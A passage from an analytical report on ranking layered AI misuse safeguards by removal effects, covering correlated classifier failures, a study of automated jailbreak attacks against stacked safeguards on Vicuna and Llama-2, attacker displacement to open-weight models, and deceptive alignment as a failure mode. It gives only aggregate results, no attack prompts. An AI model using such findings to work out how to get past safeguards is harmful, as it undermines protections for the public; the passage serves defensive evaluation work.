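| Divided by 0.04 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of passing after removing this safeguard | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Divided by 0.04 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

The ratios based on observed failures are 5, 10 and 2, as they were with independent classifiers, and would be the same for any φ. No attempt gets through unless A fails, so the ratio for A is always one divided by A's failure probability. An analyst working from logs of failed attempts would therefore keep ranking A above C, however much A and B overlapped. The ratios based on removal put C above A. Gansch and colleagues also calculate the effect of several interventions at once, which corresponds to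 group removal.

Reactor analysts face this choice when they put a real breakdown or outage into a risk model. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes software for such models, describe three ways to calculate the effect of a component that is out of action:

- If its absence has nothing to do with the other components, the analyst leaves their failure probabilities alone.
- If it may have failed from a common cause, the analyst raises the others' failure probabilities to allow for that.
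- To remove a whole group, the analyst treats the common cause as certain, so that every component in the group is out of action.

Suppose two similar monitoring servers are each down 1% of the time, with a β of 0.2. If engineers find one down and don't know why, the chance that the other is also down is about 21%, but if they switched the first off for maintenance, the chance is still 1%. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's analysts, lists a failed component and one that is out for testing or maintenance as separate cases.

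A removal ranking needs the first calculation, because the developer only imagines that a safeguard is gone. After someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats A, the second calculation is more appropriate until the developer has tested the jailbreak on B. Bäckström and colleagues describe software that works similarly. If the related components pass a test, the user can rule out the common cause, which lowers the estimated risk.

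### Does a weaker but different safeguard deserve priority?

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. They discuss alignment, which means making AI systems themselves avoid harmful behaviour, rather than stopping people who misuse them. But their argument concerns layers of protection in general, so it could also apply to misuse safeguards.

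The usual argument for layering safeguards is that no single one is reliable enough. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would almost never all fail together if their failures were independent, but would do so with probability 0.1 if their failures were perfectly correlated. So a safeguard that shares few weaknesses with the rest could be worth more than a stronger one that shares many.

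The running example supports this. Suppose the developer already has B and can add only one more safeguard. A fails on 0.2 of attempts and C on 0.5. But when φ is 0.5, A fails on 0.8 of the attempts that get past B, while C still fails on 0.5. A and B together would leave 80 units of harm, and B and C together would leave 50. C is the better choice, although it fails two and a half times as often as A overall. Any safeguard that fails independently of B would beat A if it stopped more than a fifth of attempts.

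The argument depends on what the developer already has. With no other safeguard in place, correlation doesn't matter, and A is much better than C because it leaves 200 units of harm rather than 500. The argument also holds only if any one technique is enough to prevent the harm, as Dung and Mai assume in their calculation. If each safeguard is the only protection on a different route, a single failure can lead to disaster. Correlation then reduces the chance that at least one fails. For A and B, that chance would be 0.28 if they were independent and 0.22 if φ were 0.5.

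The argument also assumes that researchers can tell which techniques have correlated failures, which is harder to check. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that AI systems learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims. Three techniques that are cheap to use with today's systems, including training on human ratings, share almost all of their failure modes. The comparison supports combining AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one failure mode clearly applies to both, namely that AI systems may generalise from their training in dangerous ways.

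Counting shared failure modes is a rough substitute for measuring correlation, because it gives likely and unlikely conditions the same weight. Two techniques that share six conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of arising, would fail together because of them at most 0.6% of the time. Two that share a single condition with a 5% chance could fail together far more often. Some classifications are also uncertain. Iterated amplification is listed in the table as having no problems with deception and collusion, but according to the accompanying text, it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and present it as a demonstration that such comparisons are possible. The analysis shows that overlap deserves attention, but it can't rank the techniques reliably.

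Adding a dissimilar technique can also be impractical. Some of the alignment techniques need a different way of building AI systems, and Dung and Mai note that nobody knows whether they would work with current ones. Misuse safeguards are usually easier to combine, since a classifier, an account check and DNA screening can all run at once. Each still adds costs and false alarms, as Littlewood and Strigini point out for intrusion detectors.

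Developers comparing misuse safeguards can send the same set of attempts through both classifiers and count how many get past each one and how many get past both. These counts are better evidence than a list of shared weaknesses.

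## What have tests of layered AI safeguards found?

A developer who wants two safeguards to fail independently might have separate teams build them. Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago in N-version programming, the majority-vote scheme that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. The engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a missile-defence system from the same specification. After each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs,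 about ten times as many as expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Every common fault found in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared university didn't explain the overlap. Some mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one student remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed on all 37 inputs that the second failed on, so using it as a backup for the second would have prevented none of those failures.

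Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. They had tested only one small program, and they said that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less so than the theory predicted.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

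In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, whereas all the students had written in Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many shared a mistake in geometry, this time about the smallest circle that contains three points.

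Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good partners could outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each, presumably because at least two of their members shared the circle mistake, so voting couldn't correct it.

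In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. About 66% of the pairs of solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. That share was only 24% when one model wrote all five. Asking a model for an unconventional solution, another way to add variety, made almost no difference.

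This suggests that two classifiers built from the same base model could share many failures even if their instructions differ, although the evidence comes from programs rather than classifiers. The programs were also tested under easier conditions than safeguards face, because nobody was searching for inputs that would make several of them fail at once.

### Three meanings of failing together

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured joint failure under attack in seven layered safeguards. One is a guard classifier, a separate model that judges both requests and responses, so it does the work of both A and B in the running example. Two filters look for unusual text, and two probes read the protected model's internal activity. A standing instruction encourages the model to refuse. The last safeguard runs several altered copies of each request and returns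 a response from the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They focused on Vicuna because it refuses less readily, and joint failures can't be measured if the safeguards hardly ever fail. They ran an automated attack three times against each safeguard, giving it information about the safeguard it faced. The attack sought help with 100 harmful tasks, and another AI model judged the responses. With no safeguards, it succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna and 15% against Llama-2.

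"Failing together" could then mean any of these:

- The attacker can get help with the same tasks past either safeguard, using a different prompt for each.
- The same prompt gets past both safeguards.
- An attack on the whole stack succeeds.

Suppose an attacker can get help with the same 60 tasks out of 100 whether A or B is the only safeguard, but needs a different prompt for each safeguard. Counted by task, the failures coincide and φ is 1. But if B would catch every prompt that beats A, no prompt would get past both. The φ in the formula for joint failures describes safeguards that face the same prompt, so a developer who calculated it by task would put the wrong number into the risk model.

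The correct φ also doesn't predict the outcome of a new attack on the whole stack. The attacker may find prompts that beat A and B at once, and one safeguard may change the input that the next one receives.

### What two attacks on an unprotected model have in common

Alotaibi and Ahmed first calculated φ by task. On Vicuna, it was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard classifier. On their own, these values look like good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

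However, φ between repeated runs of the attacks on unprotected Vicuna also averaged 0.62. Those runs had no safeguards, so shared weaknesses in safeguards can't have caused the agreement. Five of the 15 safeguard pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.03. The three pairs of unprotected runs varied by more than that (0.56, 0.64 and 0.66), so none of the safeguard pairs can be distinguished from having no safeguards.

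The six pairs that included the guard classifier had much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard failed too rarely for its failures to overlap much with those of the other safeguards.

Much of the agreement comes from differences in task difficulty, which is consistent with the difficulty model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily unprotected Vicuna helped with each task, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. On Llama-2 it accounts for only 34%, but the attack succeeded too rarely there for a stable comparison with unprotected runs.

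The safeguards still aren't independent. An attempt that gets past two of them does the same harm whether they share a flaw or the task was easy, but the remedy depends on the cause. Dung and Mai's advice to prefer dissimilar techniques works best when similarity causes the overlap. If easy tasks cause most of it, a new safeguard that works differently but is no stronger may overlap with the old ones almost as much. The developer might do better to train the model to resist those tasks.

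The AI grader made mistakes, so one of the two authors also read 618 of the responses, mostly ones that were hard for it to grade, and judged more of them harmful than the original grading had. With the author's labels, success rates rose by up to 0.06, and none of the 15 pairs was above the level for unprotected runs.

### When every safeguard sees the same prompt

To measure failures on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each safeguard on 800 prompts that the attacks on Vicuna had produced. Two safeguards blocked none of them, two others blocked 7 and 30, and the guard classifier blocked 786.

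The results of the two safeguards that blocked nothing have a φ of 1 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. An analyst who saw only the φ between the two safeguards might call them perfect substitutes and keep one, even though it blocked nothing.

Removing one safeguard at a time can't distinguish these two situations, because the effect is zero in both. Removing several together can, but running the unprotected model on the same prompts takes less work.

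In 18 of the 21 pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, at most one safeguard changes how the model generates its response. For those 18 pairs, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict φ to within 0.04 just from how closely each safeguard's results matched the unprotected model's. They ran this part of the experiment only once, so we don't know how much the figures would vary between runs.

The Llama-2 results show why the number of blocked prompts is a poor measure of protection. One probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which ones succeeded, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A text filter blocked only 295 but had a much larger effect, since many of those would have succeeded. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) similarly found that the accuracy of a check on AI agents' actions did not by itself predict how much the check added to others.

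### Removing the guard classifier

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards together, with and without the guard classifier. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded under their main attack. The prediction for the six safeguards counts a task as a success only if the attack had beaten each one separately.

| Safeguards in place | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.15 |
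| Guard classifier alone | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The other six, predicted | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| The other six, measured | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.02 | 0 |

On Vicuna, the guard's removal effect is 0.57 − 0.02 = 0.55, meaning that 55 more attempts in every 100 get through without it. On Llama-2 the effect is only 0.06, because most attempts fail against that model even with no safeguards.

Nobody measured the effect of removing each of the other six safeguards individually. In the table, removing all six raises attack success on Vicuna only from 0.02 to 0.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If adding a safeguard never helps an attacker, removing any one of the six can't raise success by more than removing them all. The guard would then rank first by a wide margin under this attack, and the order of the other six would be unknown.

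The same figures also give Shapley values if the six are treated as one safeguard. The guard prevents 0.71 when added first and 0.55 when added last, averaging 0.63. The six prevent 0.17 when added first and about 0.01 when added last, averaging 0.09. The six therefore get about an eighth of the credit for the stack's performance, although removing them would barely change that performance.

The stack without the guard was also weaker than predicted from the separate tests, with an attack success rate of 0.57 instead of 0.47. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same pattern in four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, where the measured rate was 0.07 to 0.09 above the prediction. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together did slightly better than the best of them alone, which had let through 0.65 of attacks.

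They attribute these gaps to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack could produce gaps of a similar size. Two separate runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on about 0.74 of the tasks. With a φ of 0.62, both runs succeed on:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

An analyst who treated those two runs as tests of two safeguards would predict that stacking them lets through 0.67. The true figure is 0.74 because the stack contains no safeguards, so interaction between safeguards can't explain the 0.07 gap.

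Whichever explanation is right, a developer who tests safeguards separately and counts only the tasks that get past every one is likely to overestimate the protection. The error grows with the number of safeguards, because a task has to succeed in every test to count and a single unlucky run excludes it.

### False refusals in the assembled stack

Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in the false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the stack 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful tasks. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of them. If the full stack had refused only the requests that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone, it would have refused 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused.

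A plausible cause of this gap is that the standing instruction and the majority vote both change how the model responds, and together they produce refusals that neither produces alone. Random variation in the attack can't explain the gap, because harmless requests involve no attack and the result was identical in all three repeats.

The stack did even worse on another 400 harmless requests from a test for excessive caution, refusing all but two. Both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals. Llama-2 refused half of the first set without any safeguards, and it refused every request in both sets with all seven.

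Removing a safeguard can therefore be judged by how much it reduces false refusals as well as by how many more attacks succeed. Removing the guard classifier from the Vicuna stack lowers the false refusal rate only from 0.83 to 0.82 but raises the attack's success rate from 0.02 to 0.57. Removing the other six safeguards and keeping the guard lowers the false refusal rate from 0.83 to 0.26 and raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.03. Against this one attack, a developer would almost certainly keep the guard and drop the rest.

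### The ranking under a second attack

That decision looks less safe under a different kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard again with a second automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries per task. Against unprotected Vicuna, it succeeded on 22% of attempts, compared with 74% for the first attack. But it got past the guard classifier on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first, and more tries can't explain that increase.

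Under the second attack, the guard on its own lowers the success rate only from 0.22 to 0.19. The standing instruction, which made no measurable difference under the first attack, lowers it to 0.07. A developer who had no safeguards and expected only the second attack would therefore add the instruction first. The instruction also has the highest false-refusal rate of the seven, 0.39 on the 100 harmless requests.

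These comparisons may understate both safeguards. In the main experiment, the attack on a protected model started from the results of the attack on the unprotected one, so it had a head start. If the second attack also had this head start, its success rate against unprotected Vicuna is too low for a fair comparison.

A real attacker could also use both attacks. If an attempt counts as a success when either attack works, an unprotected Vicuna would let through 76% of attempts. The guard alone would let through 21%, and every other safeguard alone would let through more than two-thirds. The guard is again clearly the best single safeguard, but it fails seven times as often as it did against the first attack alone. The other six safeguards would then have more attempts to catch, which weakens the case for dropping them.

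The second attack confirmed the result about pairs. The correlation (φ) between runs against unprotected Vicuna was lower, at 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded it, by 0.03. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the association.

A safeguard's effect also depends on the model it protects. In a test that reused the prompts from the attack on the unprotected model, the majority vote lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 0.76 to 0.54. On Llama-2, the rate was 0.15 without the vote and 0.17 with it. A developer who applied a ranking from Vicuna to Llama-2 would expect a benefit from the vote that this test didn't find.

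Both models are far smaller and older than the systems that developers now protect, so the numbers shouldn't go into a risk model of a current service. The experiment's design is more useful. To rank seven safeguards by removal, a developer would attack the full stack and then seven versions of it, each missing one safeguard. Testing two kinds of attack on two models would give 28 removal effects. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results provide two of them, both for the guard classifier.

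A developer can build such a table gradually from tests it already runs. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers could be compared with the same kind of attack on the full service. The second attack would need to adapt to the classifiers instead of replaying prompts that worked without them.

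## What happens when attackers respond to the safeguards?

Removing a safeguard from a risk model usually changes one number but not how the attackers behave. In the running example, 20 people a year try the same route with or without the request classifier (A). Real attackers might notice its removal. Some would come back from a rival's system, others would try more often, and the news could attract people who had never planned an attack. Attackers can also change their methods, as when Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack got past the guard classifier on 19% of attempts instead of 3%.

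A plain removal effect is based on the assumption that attackers behave the same after the safeguard is gone, though analysts seldom state it. The time-cost model relaxes this assumption slightly by letting attackers give up, but it doesn't let them switch routes. Risk analysts debated the assumption at length after the US government tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

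In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the harm it expected terrorists to cause with them. Its model was an event tree with 17 stages. At some stages the terrorists choose something, such as a target, and at others the authorities have a chance to stop them. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' choices, much as they would estimate the chance that a valve fails.

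DHS asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical errors and needless complexity. It also questioned how the model represented terrorists. One chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, argues that the probabilities of attackers' choices should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the model's estimate of deaths per attack would rise, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay where the experts had set it. Fixed probabilities are also unsuitable when terrorists can watch the government's preparations and react to them.

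The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends that DHS keep event trees but add models of attackers who pursue a goal, and it describes several. In one, the analyst deletes the probabilities at each of the terrorists' choices and assumes they take the branch with the highest expected damage. In another, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The report also advises against basing any decisions on the 2006 model until DHS has corrected it.

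Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all committee members, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Experts would have given small probabilities to that target and to planes as the weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a low figure for one target can be correct when there are thousands of targets, and the total risk across them may still be large. The more serious fault is that a fixed probability stays the same when a target's defences are removed, even though an attack on it should become more likely.

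DHS (2008) answered with a technical review, which included a poll of risk analysts and a survey of studies that had applied probability to intelligent adversaries. In 2010 Ezell, Bennett and colleagues published a fuller defence. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist's choice or an earthquake. Analysts can turn what intelligence agencies learn about terrorists' activities, motives and abilities into probabilities, they said, and use these alongside other models of terrorists' behaviour. In their view, multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences gives a useful first indication of risk.

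This seems a fair defence of the model as an estimate of today's risk, and it resembles Littlewood and Strigini's argument about computer security. But ranking safeguards by removal requires predicting what attackers would do if one were missing, and intelligence reports describe how attackers behave with the current safeguards in place.

### What the attacker knows

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues with a series of invented cases. In the simplest, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore carries out the third-ranked attack, whatever order the experts chose.

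In their next case, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defender's analysis. The attacker can strike one of two ports, with a 0.6 probability of success at the first and 0.3 at the second. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each. An analyst who looks only at the probabilities of success expects an attack on the first port and spends the whole budget there.

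Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the first port would work. The attacker will strike there with probability 0.6 and otherwise try the second port. The lives saved on average are:

Defend the first port only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defend both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Defending both is now better only because the attacker will know something different when choosing. The defender has the same information as before.

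An attacker who can investigate both ports attacks only when success is certain, which is 72% of the time. Without any research, the attacker always attacks but succeeds only 60% of the time. Research therefore makes attacks rarer but successful attacks more common. Brown and Cox call the case in which the attacker can investigate both ports the one with the lowest risk, because it is the only one in which there may be no attack, but their own figures suggest it is not.

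Another of their cases shows how past records can mislead a defender. Method 1 succeeded in 46% of 1,100 attacks and method 2 in 11% of 1,011, so the defender strengthens the defences against method 1. But elite attackers carried out nearly all the method 1 attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the method 2 attacks.

| Attackers | Success with method 1 | Success with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
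| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Both groups together | 46% | 11% |

For either group, method 2 succeeds about twice as often as method 1. A defender who drives attackers from method 1 to method 2 would therefore roughly double the attackers' success rate. An AI developer could make this mistake by comparing success rates in its logs, because a method can look well guarded when only unskilled attackers have used it.

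Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations he had already admitted in his own paper. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he had refuted none of their examples. They also thought that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know could be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They advise listing all the attack probabilities the defender can't rule out and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases.

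*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a method that combines risk analysis with game theory. (Banks and Brown had both served on the committee that criticised DHS.) *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how the method works. The analyst writes down beliefs about the opponent's aims, abilities, knowledge and reasoning, then solves the problem from the opponent's side. Because the beliefs are uncertain, the result is a probability for each thing the opponent might do.

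This provides the probabilities that Ezell and colleagues want and derives them from an analysis, as the committee wants. To rank safeguards, an analyst would repeat the calculation with each one missing, and the attackers' choices would change in response. The method also avoids the common game theory assumption that each side fully knows the other's situation, which *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls strict and unrealistic. However, the method can't supply knowledge that the analyst lacks, so Brown and Cox's objection still applies.

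### When attackers have another route

To include displacement in the running example, suppose that attackers can also use a second route, such as another company's model, which safeguards A, B and C don't cover. If all the attackers used it, they would cause 30 units of expected harm a year. They know how much harm they could cause through each route and take the more harmful one.

With all three safeguards in place, the first route offers 10 units, so the attackers take the second and the present risk is 30 units instead of 10.

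| Safeguards in place | First route offers | Second route offers | Expected harm | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 30 | 30 | – |
| All but A | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| All but B | 100 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| All but C | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Without the second route, the effects were 40, 90 and 10 units. Removing the account checks (C) now changes nothing, because attackers would still prefer the second route. Perfecting any of the three safeguards also gains nothing, because attackers have already left the route those safeguards protect. The developer could save up to 20 units by helping to close the second route, but beyond that point attackers would return to the first.

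Removing the response classifier (B) would add 70 units because the attackers, who all use the second route today, would switch back. An analyst who treated their present choices as fixed would make a different error and conclude that removing B would have no effect.

The better the second route is, the less each removal matters:

| Safeguards removed | No second route | Second route offers 30 | Offers 60 | Offers 120 |
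|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 490 | 470 | 440 | 380 |

In the last column, every safeguard looks worthless when removed alone, yet removing both classifiers would add 380 units. So a good alternative for attackers is a poor reason to dismantle the safeguards. Such an alternative does support the argument on the AI Lab Watch blog that a developer need only avoid adding to the help attackers can get elsewhere, as long as the developer checks whole sets of safeguards. The developer would also have to keep checking that the second route is still open. If it closed, expected harm would fall to 10 units with all three safeguards, but only to 20 without C.

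Some attackers can't switch routes. If half can use only the first route, the removal effects are halfway between the two cases, at 30 units for A, 80 for B and 5 for C.

Safeguards that cover both routes keep their value. Suppose the figures of 10 and 30 already allow for DNA screening that stops half of the attempts on either route. Without screening, the routes would yield 20 and 60 units, attackers would take the second, and expected harm would rise by 30. Screening therefore ranks above A, and a perfect version would prevent the remaining 30 units. C also stops half of the attempts that reach it, but its removal effect is zero because it protects only the route that attackers have abandoned.

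### How good the other route is for AI misuse

Attackers could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers or account checks. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares refusals in 52 models from 10 developers, including releases from 2026. SecureBio had experts write 398 requests that models should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 harmless ones that models should answer. The most cautious model refused nearly all of the dangerous requests, the least cautious refused under 10%, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

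SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

A closed model's safeguards could still prevent a great deal of harm if it is the first model to offer some dangerous ability, because attackers have no equally good alternative until open models catch up. By then the developer may have released a stronger model whose safeguards matter for the same reason. But because closed models' lead is short, a removal ranking can go out of date within months. For example, the second route might offer 30 units when the analyst does the calculation and 120 when the developer acts on it.

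The refusal rates measure how models respond to plain requests, not how much harm attackers could do by the second route. SecureBio has yet to add tests of resistance to jailbreaks. For open-weight models, the rates probably overstate the protection, since users can train the refusals away. But a model without safeguards adds little risk if it can't give useful help. The four-month lead is also for general capability, and the lead in biology could be longer or shorter.

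The second route can also be another closed model, whose safeguards may change without notice. Over three months, SecureBio saw refusals of dangerous requests rise by almost 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, after Google added a check outside the model. Refusals fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A decision at a rival company could therefore change the removal effects of a developer's own safeguards.

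### When attackers can keep trying

So far, each attempt in the running example has met each safeguard once. In a separate variant, every attacker can make several tries, and one success gets the assistant's full help. The two classifiers together pass 2% of tries (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Account bans replace C and stop each attacker after 5 tries, compared with 100 without bans. They don't block any individual request.

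If the tries are independent, the chance of getting through at least once in n tries is one minus the chance of failing every time:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

| Safeguard removed | Chance per try | Tries | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 5 | 10% |
| A | 0.1 | 5 | 41% |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 67% |
| Bans | 0.02 | 100 | 87% |

The bans rank first, although a test that sent requests one at a time and counted how many each safeguard stopped would have shown no benefit from them.

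The bans' rank depends on how many times attackers would try without them and on whether banned attackers can return under new identities. The bans rank above A only if attackers would otherwise make at least 27 tries, and above B only if they would make at least 56. An attacker who returned under three more identities would have 20 tries in all and a 33% chance of getting through. With 20 identities, the bans would achieve nothing. Much of their value therefore comes from the identity checks behind them.

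The calculation also assumes that each try has the same 2% chance of success, whatever happened before. If one attacker in ten has the skill to get through on 20% of tries and the others never succeed, the average is still 2% per try. But 6.7% of attackers get through with 5 tries and 10% with 100, so removing the bans adds only about 3 percentage points. If attackers learn from their failures, the assumption instead understates the effect of bans, because the later tries that bans prevent would have been the most likely to succeed.

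DHS's bioterrorism model had a similar weakness. It allowed for repeated attacks but gave each further one the same chance of escaping interception. If that chance is 0.9, a first success leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 successful attacks, counting the first. A National Academies committee pointed out that DHS's original formula gave 1.25 and its replacement gave 91. The committee doubted that even the correct formula would be realistic, because any attack the authorities detected would change the defences and therefore all the later probabilities.

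### Deterrence

Some people never attempt an attack because they expect to fail or get caught. Brown and Cox note that this deterrence matters a great deal in security but is irrelevant in models of engineered systems, because parts such as valves don't choose whether to fail. They suggest that defenders should sometimes publish credible information about their defences to make attacks look less worthwhile.

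An event tree that starts with an attempt leaves this out, because the people whom a safeguard deterred never enter the tree. Suppose, in the original version of the running example with one route, that the account checks (C) deter some people as well as stopping half of the attempts that reach them. The 20 attempts a year are then what remains. If 40 people would try without C, removing it raises expected harm to:

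40 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40 units

C's removal effect is therefore 30 units instead of 10. If more than 50 people would try, C ranks above A. An analyst can't count these people from the developer's records, which is one reason models omit them.

The estimate could easily overstate C's benefit. People deterred by account checks are probably less determined and less able than those who try anyway, so their chance of success would be lower than 5%. Others may switch to a rival's service, in which case total harm falls by less than estimated, or not at all.

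Deterrence also depends on what people believe about a safeguard. A secret classifier deters nobody until people learn about it, while a published promise to report offenders to the police may deter people even if the developer rarely keeps it. An analyst should treat the announcement and the safeguard as separate entries in the model, because quietly removing the safeguard would leave the deterrence in place for a time.

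Visible defences can also attract attackers instead of deterring them. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who studies how the defender has spent the budget, on the theory that people protect what they value most.

### When defenders respond too

A plain removal also measures the effect of losing a safeguard for a whole year with no response from the developer. In practice, a developer who discovers a fault will tighten another safeguard, shut the service or patch the fault, as Anthropic did with Fable in less than a month.

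How long a failure lasts can change which failure does the most harm. With one route and no deterrence, losing B for a year adds 90 units. If the developer notices and repairs it within a month, the failure adds at most 90/12 = 7.5 units. A fault in C that nobody notices all year adds 10. The developer might therefore benefit from improving its monitoring of C, even though removing B has nine times the effect of removing C.

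The extra harm depends on how quickly attackers exploit the fault as well as how quickly defenders fix it. The estimate of 7.5 units is based on attempts arriving at their usual rate during the month. If news of the fault brought all 20 of the year's attempts into that month, the extra harm would be the full 90 units.

A developer who drops a safeguard on purpose can also compensate in advance. Suppose the developer tightens A before dropping B, so that A fails on 10% of attempts instead of 20%. Expected harm then rises from 10 to 50 units rather than to 100, but honest users get more refusals.

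The three-move model that the committee recommended to DHS includes part of this, because the government gets a second turn after the attack. In that turn, the government can use only what it bought in the first, such as stored vaccines. For a developer, the equivalent would be staff who can retrain a classifier quickly or a tested way to suspend access.

### Which model of the attacker to use

Assuming that attackers always pick the better of two routes means assuming they are perfectly informed, which is extreme. The method of Rios Insua and colleagues can represent attackers who know less. For example, attackers might know what the first route offers but have to guess about the second. The analyst thinks an attacker's guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 units. The true figure is 30, so the guesses are right on average.

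With all three safeguards in place, the first route offers 10 units, and an attacker takes the second if the guess is above 10. That happens with probability 5/6, so the present risk is:

5/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 10 = 26.7 units

Repeating the calculation with each safeguard missing gives the last row of this table. The first row is the original example, in which all attackers use the first route whatever happens.

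| Attackers | Present risk | Remove A | Remove B | Remove C | Perfect any one safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | +40 | +90 | +10 | −10 |
| Best-responding | 30 | +20 | +70 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly informed | 26.7 | +20 | +73.3 | 0 | +3.3 |

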